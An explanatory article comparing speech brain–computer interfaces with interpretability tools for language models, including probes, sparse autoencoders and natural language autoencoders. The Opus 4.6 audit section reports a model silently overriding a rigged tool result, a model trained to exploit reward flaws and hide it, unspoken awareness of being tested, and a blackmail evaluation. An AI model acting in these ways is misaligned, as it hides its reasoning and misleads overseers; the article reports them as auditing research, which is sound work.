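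Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a speech decoder. Each of 256 electrodes supplies a spike count and a measure of spike-band power, which makes 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts these numbers into new probabilities for the 39 phonemes, or speech sounds, of American English. A language model based on counts of short word sequences then finds likely sentences, and a large language model rescores the best ones. The final sentence appears a median of 1.8 seconds after the person stops speaking, and most of that time is spent running the language models.

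Speech implants first reached a large vocabulary in 2023, in a study with Pat Bennett, a woman with ALS (Stanford Medicine, 2023). She had four 64-electrode arrays, two of them in the part of the motor cortex that controls the face and mouth. After four months of twice-weekly sessions, the system decoded her attempted speech at 62 words per minute, compared with about 160 in natural conversation. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* gives word error rates of 9.1% with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8% with 125,000.

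Another system from 2023 used 253 electrodes on the surface of the brain and a vocabulary of 1,024 words. It produced text, a synthetic voice and the facial movements of an avatar. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports a median speed of 78 words per minute and a word error rate of 25%.

Accuracy improved sharply with the next participant, Casey Harrell, who also has ALS. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) reports 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of training. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, accuracy was 90.2% at first and later rose to 97.5%.

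| System | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett, 2023 | 256, half in the motor cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Avatar system, 2023 | 253 on the surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Harrell, 2024 | 256 | 125,000 | About 32 | 2.5% |
| Harrell, 2026, attempting to speak aloud | 256 | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Harrell, 2026, moving his mouth silently | 256 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

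The last two rows come from tests in which Harrell repeated sentences from a screen. He still tried to move his mouth when he spoke silently, so this was attempted speech and not inner speech.

### Everyday use in 2026

The 2026 study followed Harrell at home for 19 months. He used the implant for more than 3,800 hours, mostly without researchers present, to talk with his family and friends and to keep a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. Before the implant, his fastest method was speaking through an expert interpreter, at about 7 words per minute. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes, compared with an average of 35.6% for BrainGate's first 14 participants.

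Harrell rated each sentence himself. He marked 53.3% as completely correct, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. The remaining 7.7% were incorrect. These figures look much worse than the 99.2% word accuracy that Card and colleagues report for their best tests, but part of the difference is arithmetic. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent, the share of sentences without any error would be

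0.992^10.7 ≈ 92% at the best accuracy, and 0.965^10.7 ≈ 68% at the accuracy for silent attempts

Harrell increasingly preferred silent attempts because they were less tiring, so 68% is the more relevant comparison. The remaining gap has several likely causes. Card and colleagues found that accuracy varied with fatigue, speaking speed and topic, and most of the home use came before they introduced their best decoder. Harrell also judged strictly, counting "cat" instead of "cats" as an error.

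Errors often sounded fluent. Harrell marked "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect. He rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, meaning at least one word was wrong, but only he could say which.

Text leaves out pitch and timing, and users have to wait until the end of a sentence for the final wording. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have therefore worked on turning brain signals directly into a voice. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that a man with ALS produced intelligible speech this way and that a 58-year-old former singer sang a scale. An AI-generated summary published with the article puts the delay at 10 milliseconds and the share of words listeners could understand at 94%, but these figures need confirmation from the researchers. A system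 with such a short delay cannot use the rest of a sentence to correct a sound, so it depends more on the recording.

Paradromics has reported fewer results so far. Paradromics (2026) announced in June that surgeons at the University of Michigan had implanted its Connexus device in the first participant of its long-term study. The participant is a woman with motor neuron disease, and the device has 421 electrodes, according to Particle.news' *Paradromics' Connexus Is Implanted in First Human Under FDA Study*. The company now states on its web page for the *Connect-One Clinical Study* that the implant decodes her neural signals into real-time speech, but it gives no vocabulary size, speed or error rate, so the implant can't be compared with the other systems.

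### Inner speech

Attempting to speak is tiring, so some users would prefer an implant that decodes words they only imagine saying. Such an implant could also expose words they meant to keep private. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied both possibilities in four people with paralysis, including Bennett and Harrell.

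The researchers first tested seven short words, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. In Bennett's recordings, a simple decoder identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. In a participant who had had a stroke, it identified 92.1% of the words she heard and 80.0% of those she tried to say. The motor cortex therefore contains information about words even when a person is only listening.

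Inner speech produced patterns similar to attempted speech, but weaker. There was also a difference in average activity that did not depend on the word, which Kunz and colleagues call the "motor-intent" dimension. As a simplified example, suppose three numbers describe the activity:

| Word | Attempted | Imagined |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | (4, 2, 5) | (2, 1, 0) |
| "no" | (−4, 2, 5) | (−2, 1, 0) |

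The sign of the first number identifies the word whether the person tries to say it or only imagines saying it, though the signal is half as strong for imagined words. The third number shows whether the person is trying to speak. A decoder that uses only the first number could output private words by mistake.

Three participants then imagined saying whole sentences while a decoder worked in real time. The training data included up to an hour of inner speech as well as earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, tested with two participants, they ranged from 26% to 54%. The participants were deliberately imagining sentences shown on a screen, which is easier to decode than ordinary thought.

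The researchers looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for by having Bennett memorise a sequence of three arrows and reproduce it with a joystick. They could decode each direction from a speech area before she moved, but not when she had only one arrow to remember or when she memorised a drawing of lines that required similar movements. The signal became stronger when they told her to remember the arrows as words. This suggests that she had been silently repeating something like "up, right, up".

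In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise during each count. An ordinary language model could have produced this rise by itself, since "three" often follows "two", so Kunz and colleagues used a model that treated each number independently. The rise must therefore have come from the recording.

Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation, for example, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the output was largely gibberish. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences.

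Participants had to cooperate to train these decoders, but that did not guarantee privacy afterwards. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech at better than chance. To reduce this risk, the researchers trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on existing recordings but still needs to be tested in real time. They also built a lock designed to open only when Bennett imagined a keyword, which it detected with 98.75% accuracy.

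### How much of a decoded sentence comes from the brain

Poor coverage and low resolution don't prevent useful decoding. A few hundred electrodes are enough for fluent communication because a decoder only has to recover a limited set of speech movements, and information about those movements is spread across many neurons. Tang and colleagues also decoded language separately from several brain networks, so a recording of one region can be enough to recover the gist.

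The language model makes the task easier still. Picking one word from 125,000 equally likely ones takes about 17 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the context narrows the choice to the equivalent of 100 equally likely words, the recording has to supply only 6.6 bits.

Bennett's results show how much a language model can reduce word errors. The neural network misidentified 19.7% of phonemes. If a typical word has three phonemes and the errors are independent, about 48% of words would contain at least one error. With the original language model, the word error rate was 23.8%. The researchers later reprocessed the same recordings with a better language model, which cut the word error rate by about a quarter, to 17.4%, without any new information from her brain. The phoneme error rate stayed at 19.7%.

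This helps the user, because most of the corrected words are the ones she intended. It becomes a problem when someone treats the output as evidence of what the recording contained. A sentence may be detailed because the recording was detailed or because the language model filled the gaps with plausible words, and readers can't tell which from its fluency. Researchers can test this by substituting a recording of a different sentence, or by weakening the prior, as Kunz and colleagues did. Details that remain after the substitution, or disappear when the prior is weakened, probably came more from the language model than from the brain.

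### Speech, perception and belief

"Mind reading" is too broad a term for these results because researchers have had very different success with different kinds of mental content.

| Content | What the person does | What researchers have decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech | Tries to say words | Over 99% of words in the best tests |
| Deliberate inner speech | Imagines saying a given sentence | Sentences, with word error rates of 26–54% for a large vocabulary |
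| Spontaneous inner speech | Counts, memorises or thinks freely | Some numbers and directions, but no intelligible sentences |
| Perceived content | Hears a story or watches a video | The gist, with many wrong details |
| Recalled or imagined content | Brings a known video or story to mind | The gist in some cases, less accurately |
| Unspoken belief | Takes something to be true without expressing it | Nothing in these studies |

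A belief is harder to decode because it doesn't correspond to any particular words or images. People hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. An actor can also silently rehearse a line without believing it, so even perfect decoding of inner speech would not reveal whether the person agreed with the words.

Training a decoder for beliefs would also require labelled examples. In the speech experiments, the label is the sentence on the screen, and in Horikawa's it is a caption for the video. For a belief, researchers usually have to rely on what the person tells them, which is what the decoder would be meant to check.

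In a 2010 study mentioned by Scientific American, researchers asked yes-or-no questions of a man who appeared to be unconscious and used fMRI to read his answers. He imagined playing tennis for "yes" or walking around his home for "no". The researchers could tell the two kinds of imagery apart, but they learned what he knew only because he chose to use the imagery as a code. If he had imagined tennis when the true answer was "no", the scan would have shown an equally clear "yes".

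## Information that can be decoded and information the system uses

When a decoder recovers a word from brain activity, the activity must contain information about that word. But the brain may not use that information, and the researcher may misunderstand what it means. Interpretability researchers have the same problem when they train this kind of decoder on language models.

### Pattern analysis and linear probes

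Neuroscientists call the fMRI version multi-voxel pattern analysis. Suppose they show a person pictures of faces and houses and record how each voxel responds to each picture. They then train a linear classifier, which calculates a score for every picture:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the voxel values. Training adjusts the w's and b so that, as far as possible, faces score above zero and houses below it. The researchers then test the classifier on pictures they left out of training.

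The method can find differences that disappear in an average. If two voxels respond to faces with the values (3, 1) and to houses with (1, 3), their average is 2 in both cases. With weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of zero, the method gives faces a score of 2 and houses a score of −2.

A linear probe uses the same formula and is trained and tested in the same way. The x's are now the activations in one layer of a network, such as the 12,288 numbers in GPT-3's residual stream, and sentences in the past or present tense might replace the pictures. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe, for both brains and artificial networks, as a model trained to find the best mapping from a system's activations to features that researchers have defined independently of the system. Neuroscientists were using such models by 2003, more than a decade before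 researchers applied them to artificial networks.

Studies of brains and of neural networks differ more in their data than in their method. An fMRI study may have thousands of voxels but only a few hundred noisy examples, while researchers who study a network can generate a million noiseless ones. With more voxels than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so researchers must test it on new pictures.

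A probe can be too powerful however many examples researchers use. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". All the visual information the brain has about a picture came through the eye, so a flexible enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Researchers often use only linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum, because the next neuron or layer could do roughly the same calculation. Ivanova and colleagues warn that this is only an approximation, since many dendrites and most network layers also perform nonlinear operations.

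They also recommend training models in the other direction, to predict activations from features, as Tang and colleagues did for their fMRI decoder. Suppose both speech sounds and grammar can be decoded from a brain region, but speech sounds predict 40% of the variation in its activity and grammar only 5%. The region then probably processes sounds more than grammar, which decoding alone would not have shown.

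### Reverse inference

In most fMRI studies, people do a task that involves a mental process, and researchers see which brain regions become active. Reverse inference goes the other way, inferring the process from the active region. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, gives the example of a study that compared rats suckling their pups with rats receiving cocaine. Suckling produced more activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". But the striatum might have become active for some other reason.

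Bayes' rule gives the strength of such an inference:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]

Suppose a region is active in 80% of cases where a process is present and 40% of cases where it is absent. If the process has a prior probability of 50%, its probability given the activity is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 67%. If the prior probability is 20%, the result is 33%.

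Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a frontal region known for its role in language, indicates language processing. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). With even prior odds, activity there raises the probability of language processing from 50% to 69%. The ratio of the two activation rates, known as the Bayes factor, is 2.3, and by convention a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

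Better resolution would help somewhat. Poldrack's estimate used a cube of tissue 20 mm wide. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 with a 4 mm cube at the same location and fell to 1.7 with a 40 mm cube. But the database used coarse categories such as "language", which better scanners can't fix. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* proposes training decoders across many studies, so that they account for the other tasks that activate the same region.

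Researchers can make the same mistake with an artificial neuron. If many of the texts that activate it most are about chemistry, they may call it a chemistry neuron and conclude that the model is processing something about chemistry whenever the neuron is active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false findings in the field, cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, appeared to encode a concept but did not.

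The error is worse for rare concepts. If only 1% of texts are about chemistry, and a neuron is active on 80% of those and 40% of other texts, then only 2% of the texts that activate it are about chemistry. A researcher with full access to the model can measure the 40% directly by running it on a large and varied collection of texts and counting the false alarms, although someone still has to decide which texts are about chemistry. Poldrack, by contrast, had to estimate his false-alarm rate from whatever experiments other people had published.

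### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, counted a difference as significant if noise would produce one that large less than 0.1% of the time, and ignored clusters smaller than three voxels. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports a cluster of active voxels measuring 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and another cluster in its spinal column.

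The explanation is the number of tests. A typical fMRI image has 130,000 voxels, so testing each one at a threshold of 0.1% should yield about 130 false positives from noise alone. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of 0.05 / 130,000, or about 0.0000004. This is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. Bennett and colleagues therefore used two less strict corrections, and neither left any active voxels, even with a permitted error rate of 25%. All the main software packages already offered such corrections, but 67 of the 260 fMRI studies the team checked in the 2008 volumes of the journal *NeuroImage* had not used one.

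*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activation patterns that correlated with the review's sentiment, positive or negative. Some correlations were statistically significant without a correction for the number of tests. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

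The correlations are weak enough that a standard correction should remove them, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. Even a random network gives the word "terrible" the same starting vector every time, and enough of the difference between words survives the random layers for a probe to learn which ones occur in bad reviews. The probe is decoding real information that training did not put there, so guessing is the wrong baseline for judging what a model has learned.

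The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with different random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 5/101, or about 5%. If none do, p is about 1%. The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies for each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
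|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is reliably better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better throughout | Only the middle layers are reliably better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Much better, even from the starting vectors | The final layers are reliably better |

For the places, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the researchers could still recover 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers added geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. For the film reviews, BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and the result does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

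Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in activations, have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. A separate language model explained each feature from examples, then tried to use the explanation to tell words that activated the feature from words that did not.

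In the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They failed only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, which destroyed any consistent relation between words and activations. A high score therefore means a feature responds to something describable, possibly just a single word.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the two. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

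H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is one token's share of the feature's total activation. If a single token accounts for all of it, H is 0 bits, and if eight tokens contribute equally, H is 3 bits. In trained models, H rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, H stayed lower because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. A sparse autoencoder may therefore describe a random network accurately, and it is a mistake to attribute what it finds to training.

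Neuroscientists can shuffle the labels in an experiment to see what their analysis finds by chance. But they have no untrained copy of an adult's brain, so they cannot run the randomised-network test.

### Information that is present but unused

A network may learn information in training and still not use it in a particular task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include this among their principles for studying brains and networks. They ask researchers to check how far a result depends on how it was measured, and to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. They say researchers should then find out whether the system uses the decoded information, what job each part does, how the jobs fit together, and which parts of the explanation hold when conditions or the network change.

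For the brain, Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of vision in which Grootswagers and colleagues decoded the category of an object from signals across broad parts of the visual system. Only some of those signals predicted how people categorised what they saw.

Ravichander and colleagues showed that neural networks encode linguistic properties they do not need for their task. In one case from that research, described by Ivanova and colleagues, probes could decode a property that the researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the information the probe decoded.

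With full access, a researcher can test for use by deleting what the probe detects. If the probe's constant is zero, the simplest way is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights:

x′ = x − [s / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)] × w

In the earlier example, the weights were (1, −1) and a face produced the activations (3, 1), with a score of 2. The sum of the squared weights is also 2, so the researcher subtracts (1, −1) and gets (2, 2). A house starts at (1, 3), with a score of −2, and also ends up at (2, 2), so later layers receive the same activations for both. If the model's output stays the same, the model was probably not using that information at that point. If the output changes, the researcher should also delete a random direction of similar importance, because any damage might have changed the output.

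A real network can store the same information in several directions, so researchers often train a new probe after each deletion and repeat until probes fail. The effect of a deletion is also weak evidence of where the processing occurs. Ivanova and colleagues note that deleting part-of-speech information from an early layer would harm a model even if the model did not process that information until several layers later.

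Neuroscientists cannot delete one direction from the activity of a human brain and leave the rest intact. They can instead check whether decoded information predicts behaviour, as in the vision study, or disrupt a whole region, which also disrupts everything else that region does.

### Interventions that mislead

Interventions can also mislead researchers, as Hu and colleagues show with experiments on zebra finches. When researchers briefly silenced a brain region involved in song, the birds' singing broke down at once. When they destroyed the same region permanently, the birds lost their song only temporarily. The sudden loss of the region had disrupted other circuits downstream, which later recovered. From the first experiment alone, researchers would have concluded that the region was indispensable for singing.

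In language models, the error often goes the other way, and ablation makes a part look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, and found that later parts of the model partly compensated. The amount of this self-repair, also called the hydra effect, varied from one input to another. The later parts calculate different outputs because they receive different inputs, not because the network has relearned anything, since its weights stay the same.

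Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the correct next word, and a later component adds 1. When a researcher removes the head, the later component adds 3 instead. The score falls from 4 to 3, so the head appears to have contributed only 1. To measure self-repair, the researcher runs the model again without the head but holds the later component at its original value of 1. The score now falls to 1, a drop of 3, and the difference between the two drops is the self-repair:

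3 − 1 = 2

Another test is to remove two parts together, since removing only one may have little effect if the other can take over. Li and colleagues (2016) applied this logic to mice that were preparing a movement. When they silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity recovered soon after the silencing ended, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Each side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

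### Which errors full access helps to catch

| Error | Test on a network with full access | Closest test on a living brain |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse inference | Count how often the same activity occurs without the process | Search databases of published experiments |
| Chance finding | Correct for the number of tests and repeat on new inputs | The same, with far less data |
| Crediting training with what was there anyway | Repeat the analysis with random weights | None |
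| Mistaking present information for used information | Delete the information and see whether the output changes | Check whether it predicts behaviour, or disrupt the region |
| Misjudging a part from one intervention | Hold later parts fixed, or remove several parts together | Compare brief with permanent damage, or silence several regions |

Full access can increase the number of chance findings. A researcher who tests each of GPT-3's 4.7 million MLP neurons for a link with some concept, at the salmon study's threshold of 0.1%, should expect about 4,700 false positives. But the researcher can easily repeat the test on new texts. About five of the false positives would pass a second time, and probably none would pass a third. A neuroscientist would have to bring people back to the scanner for each repetition.

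Being able to run these tests helps only if researchers choose suitable ones and run them. Random weights are a good baseline for claims about training, but other claims may need a different baseline.

### Natural language autoencoders

To use the probes described so far, a researcher must decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The tool is the closest counterpart in neural networks to decoders that turn brain activity into text.

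Brain decoders learn from labels such as the story a person was hearing, but nobody has a correct description of a language model's internal state. The researchers therefore judge a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it:

1. They take an activation h, the list of numbers in the residual stream at one token, usually from a middle or late layer.
2. The activation verbalizer, a copy of the language model, receives h in place of one token's vector and writes a description z.
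3. The activation reconstructor, made from the model's earlier layers, reads only z and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible, on average.

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared error were 0.2 and the average squared distance of the activations from h̄ were 0.8, the score would be 0.75.

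This objective doesn't require z to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To make that less likely, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

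To look for a hidden code, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled the points in them or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning. They also tested the descriptions on five tasks where they could tell what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

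Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test whether the model uses the information in a description. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. Before the model began the second line, the description already mentioned "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, turned the old and new versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they made this edit strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstructed one, the rhyme did not change. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model used this information, but the evidence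 is incomplete.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

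In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated the answer before calling the tool and relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this account.

The researchers also ran a more controlled test, using a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed individual habits but not the motive connecting them. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model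 under investigation, so it had access to what that model had learned, which may partly explain the result.

### How researchers detect invented detail

The descriptions contain many false statements, at a rate that stayed roughly constant during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Brain decoders also fill gaps with plausible words, but here researchers have the exact text the model was processing and can check any statement about it.

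In those checks, statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about details such as names and quotations. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers also deleted one statement at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true statement worsened it more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

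None of this directly verifies a statement about the model's internal state, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, because there is no text to compare the statement with. The verbalizer may also infer things that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether such statements became more or less common when they should. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test.

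Flagging a conversation on any of 50 descriptions risks false alarms from multiple comparisons, as in the salmon study. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of conversations would be flagged by accident. For comparison, the researchers checked 50 ordinary coding conversations and flagged 2, both of which were about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its writing. The share of conversations flagged generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they altered the model's internal representation of being tested.

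The measure is better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model detects a test. In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the measure flagged fewer conversations than the model's written remarks did, because the 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage. Checking every token would avoid this, but each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so a 10,000-token conversation would require about 5 million tokens of descriptions.

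## Why a fully recorded neuron can still be hard to interpret

A natural language autoencoder describes thousands of activations at once, but many researchers would rather study neurons one at a time and say what each responds to, as neuroscientists have long done with electrodes. This often fails in artificial networks, even though researchers know every activation exactly, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

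### Mixing in the instrument and mixing in the neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in the image network InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023, he reports, researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

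A voxel in a brain scan can respond to both cats and cars, but a finer instrument could separate the neurons it averages over. An artificial neuron that responds to both can't be broken down this way, because its activation is a single number that researchers already have. If the network can tell a cat from a car, the difference must show up in the activations of other neurons at the same moment.

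The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two and gives three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the simplest, a network has as many neurons as features, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a cat produces the activations (1, 1) in two neurons and a car produces (1, −1). The first neuron responds equally to both, but half the sum of the two activations gives the strength of "cat" and half the difference gives the strength of "car". The features don't overlap, so a researcher who looks at both neurons together can recover them perfectly.

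### Three features in two neurons

With a third feature, perfect recovery is no longer possible. The best a network can do is to spread three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair gives the amounts that a feature adds to neuron 1 and neuron 2. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the results. If only A is active, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, but the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although B is absent. This false reading is called interference. Replacing negative readings with zero removes it, as long as only one feature is active.

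| Active features | Neurons 1 and 2 | Readings for A, B and C | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B occur together, each is read at half its true strength, and when all three occur, they cancel out. Whether this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is active 3% of the time, but two or more are active only 0.03% of the time. The network therefore reads its features correctly on 99 of every 100 occasions when any is present. A network that gave A and B a neuron each and dropped C would miss C every time. If each feature were active half the time, however, two or more would coincide half the time, and overlapping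 would cause too many errors to be worthwhile.

Two random directions in a space with n dimensions typically interfere by about 1/√n, so interference shrinks as the space grows. In GPT-3's residual stream, which has 12,288 dimensions, that is 0.9%. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their interference partly cancels and typically comes to √(100/12,288), or about 9%. The stream could therefore hold far more than 12,288 features, provided that only a small share of them are active at once.

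### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If a network does store features this way, a researcher who wants to list them must find the directions without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a dictionary of m directions, d₁ to dₘ, where m is usually much larger than the number of activations. For each list of activations x, it calculates a strength f for every direction, sets negative strengths to zero, and rebuilds the activations from the rest:

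x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + constant

Training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating strengths to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, so that each x becomes a sum of only a few directions. The value of λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the researcher gives up to use fewer directions.

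Suppose the dictionary in the small example contains exactly A, B and C, and the strengths are the readings in the last column of the table. When A is active alone, x̂ equals x and the error is zero. When A and B are both active, each has a strength of 0.5, so x̂ is (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87). The squared error is 0.25, a quarter of the squared length of x. The autoencoder has found the right features but underestimates their strengths.

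A fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), would remove the error. With suitable thresholds, only this entry would be active whenever A and B occur together, and the penalty would be lower than for two entries at full strength. But the dictionary would then contain a separate feature for "A and B together", which the network never stored. A dictionary can therefore have a low reconstruction error even if its entries are not the network's own parts. Sparse autoencoders can also find describable features in random networks.

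Researchers nevertheless found many features this way that they had not found by studying individual neurons. Amodei's examples are "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and "genres of music that express discontent". Some features clearly affect behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

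### Coverage returns as a problem

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which he calls a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If Sonnet has a billion, those features cover about 3% of them, or less if it has more. An implant records a far smaller share of the brain's neurons, one in a billion. But neuroscientists know roughly how many neurons they are missing, whereas the figure of a billion concepts is a guess, and it isn't clear what would count as one concept.

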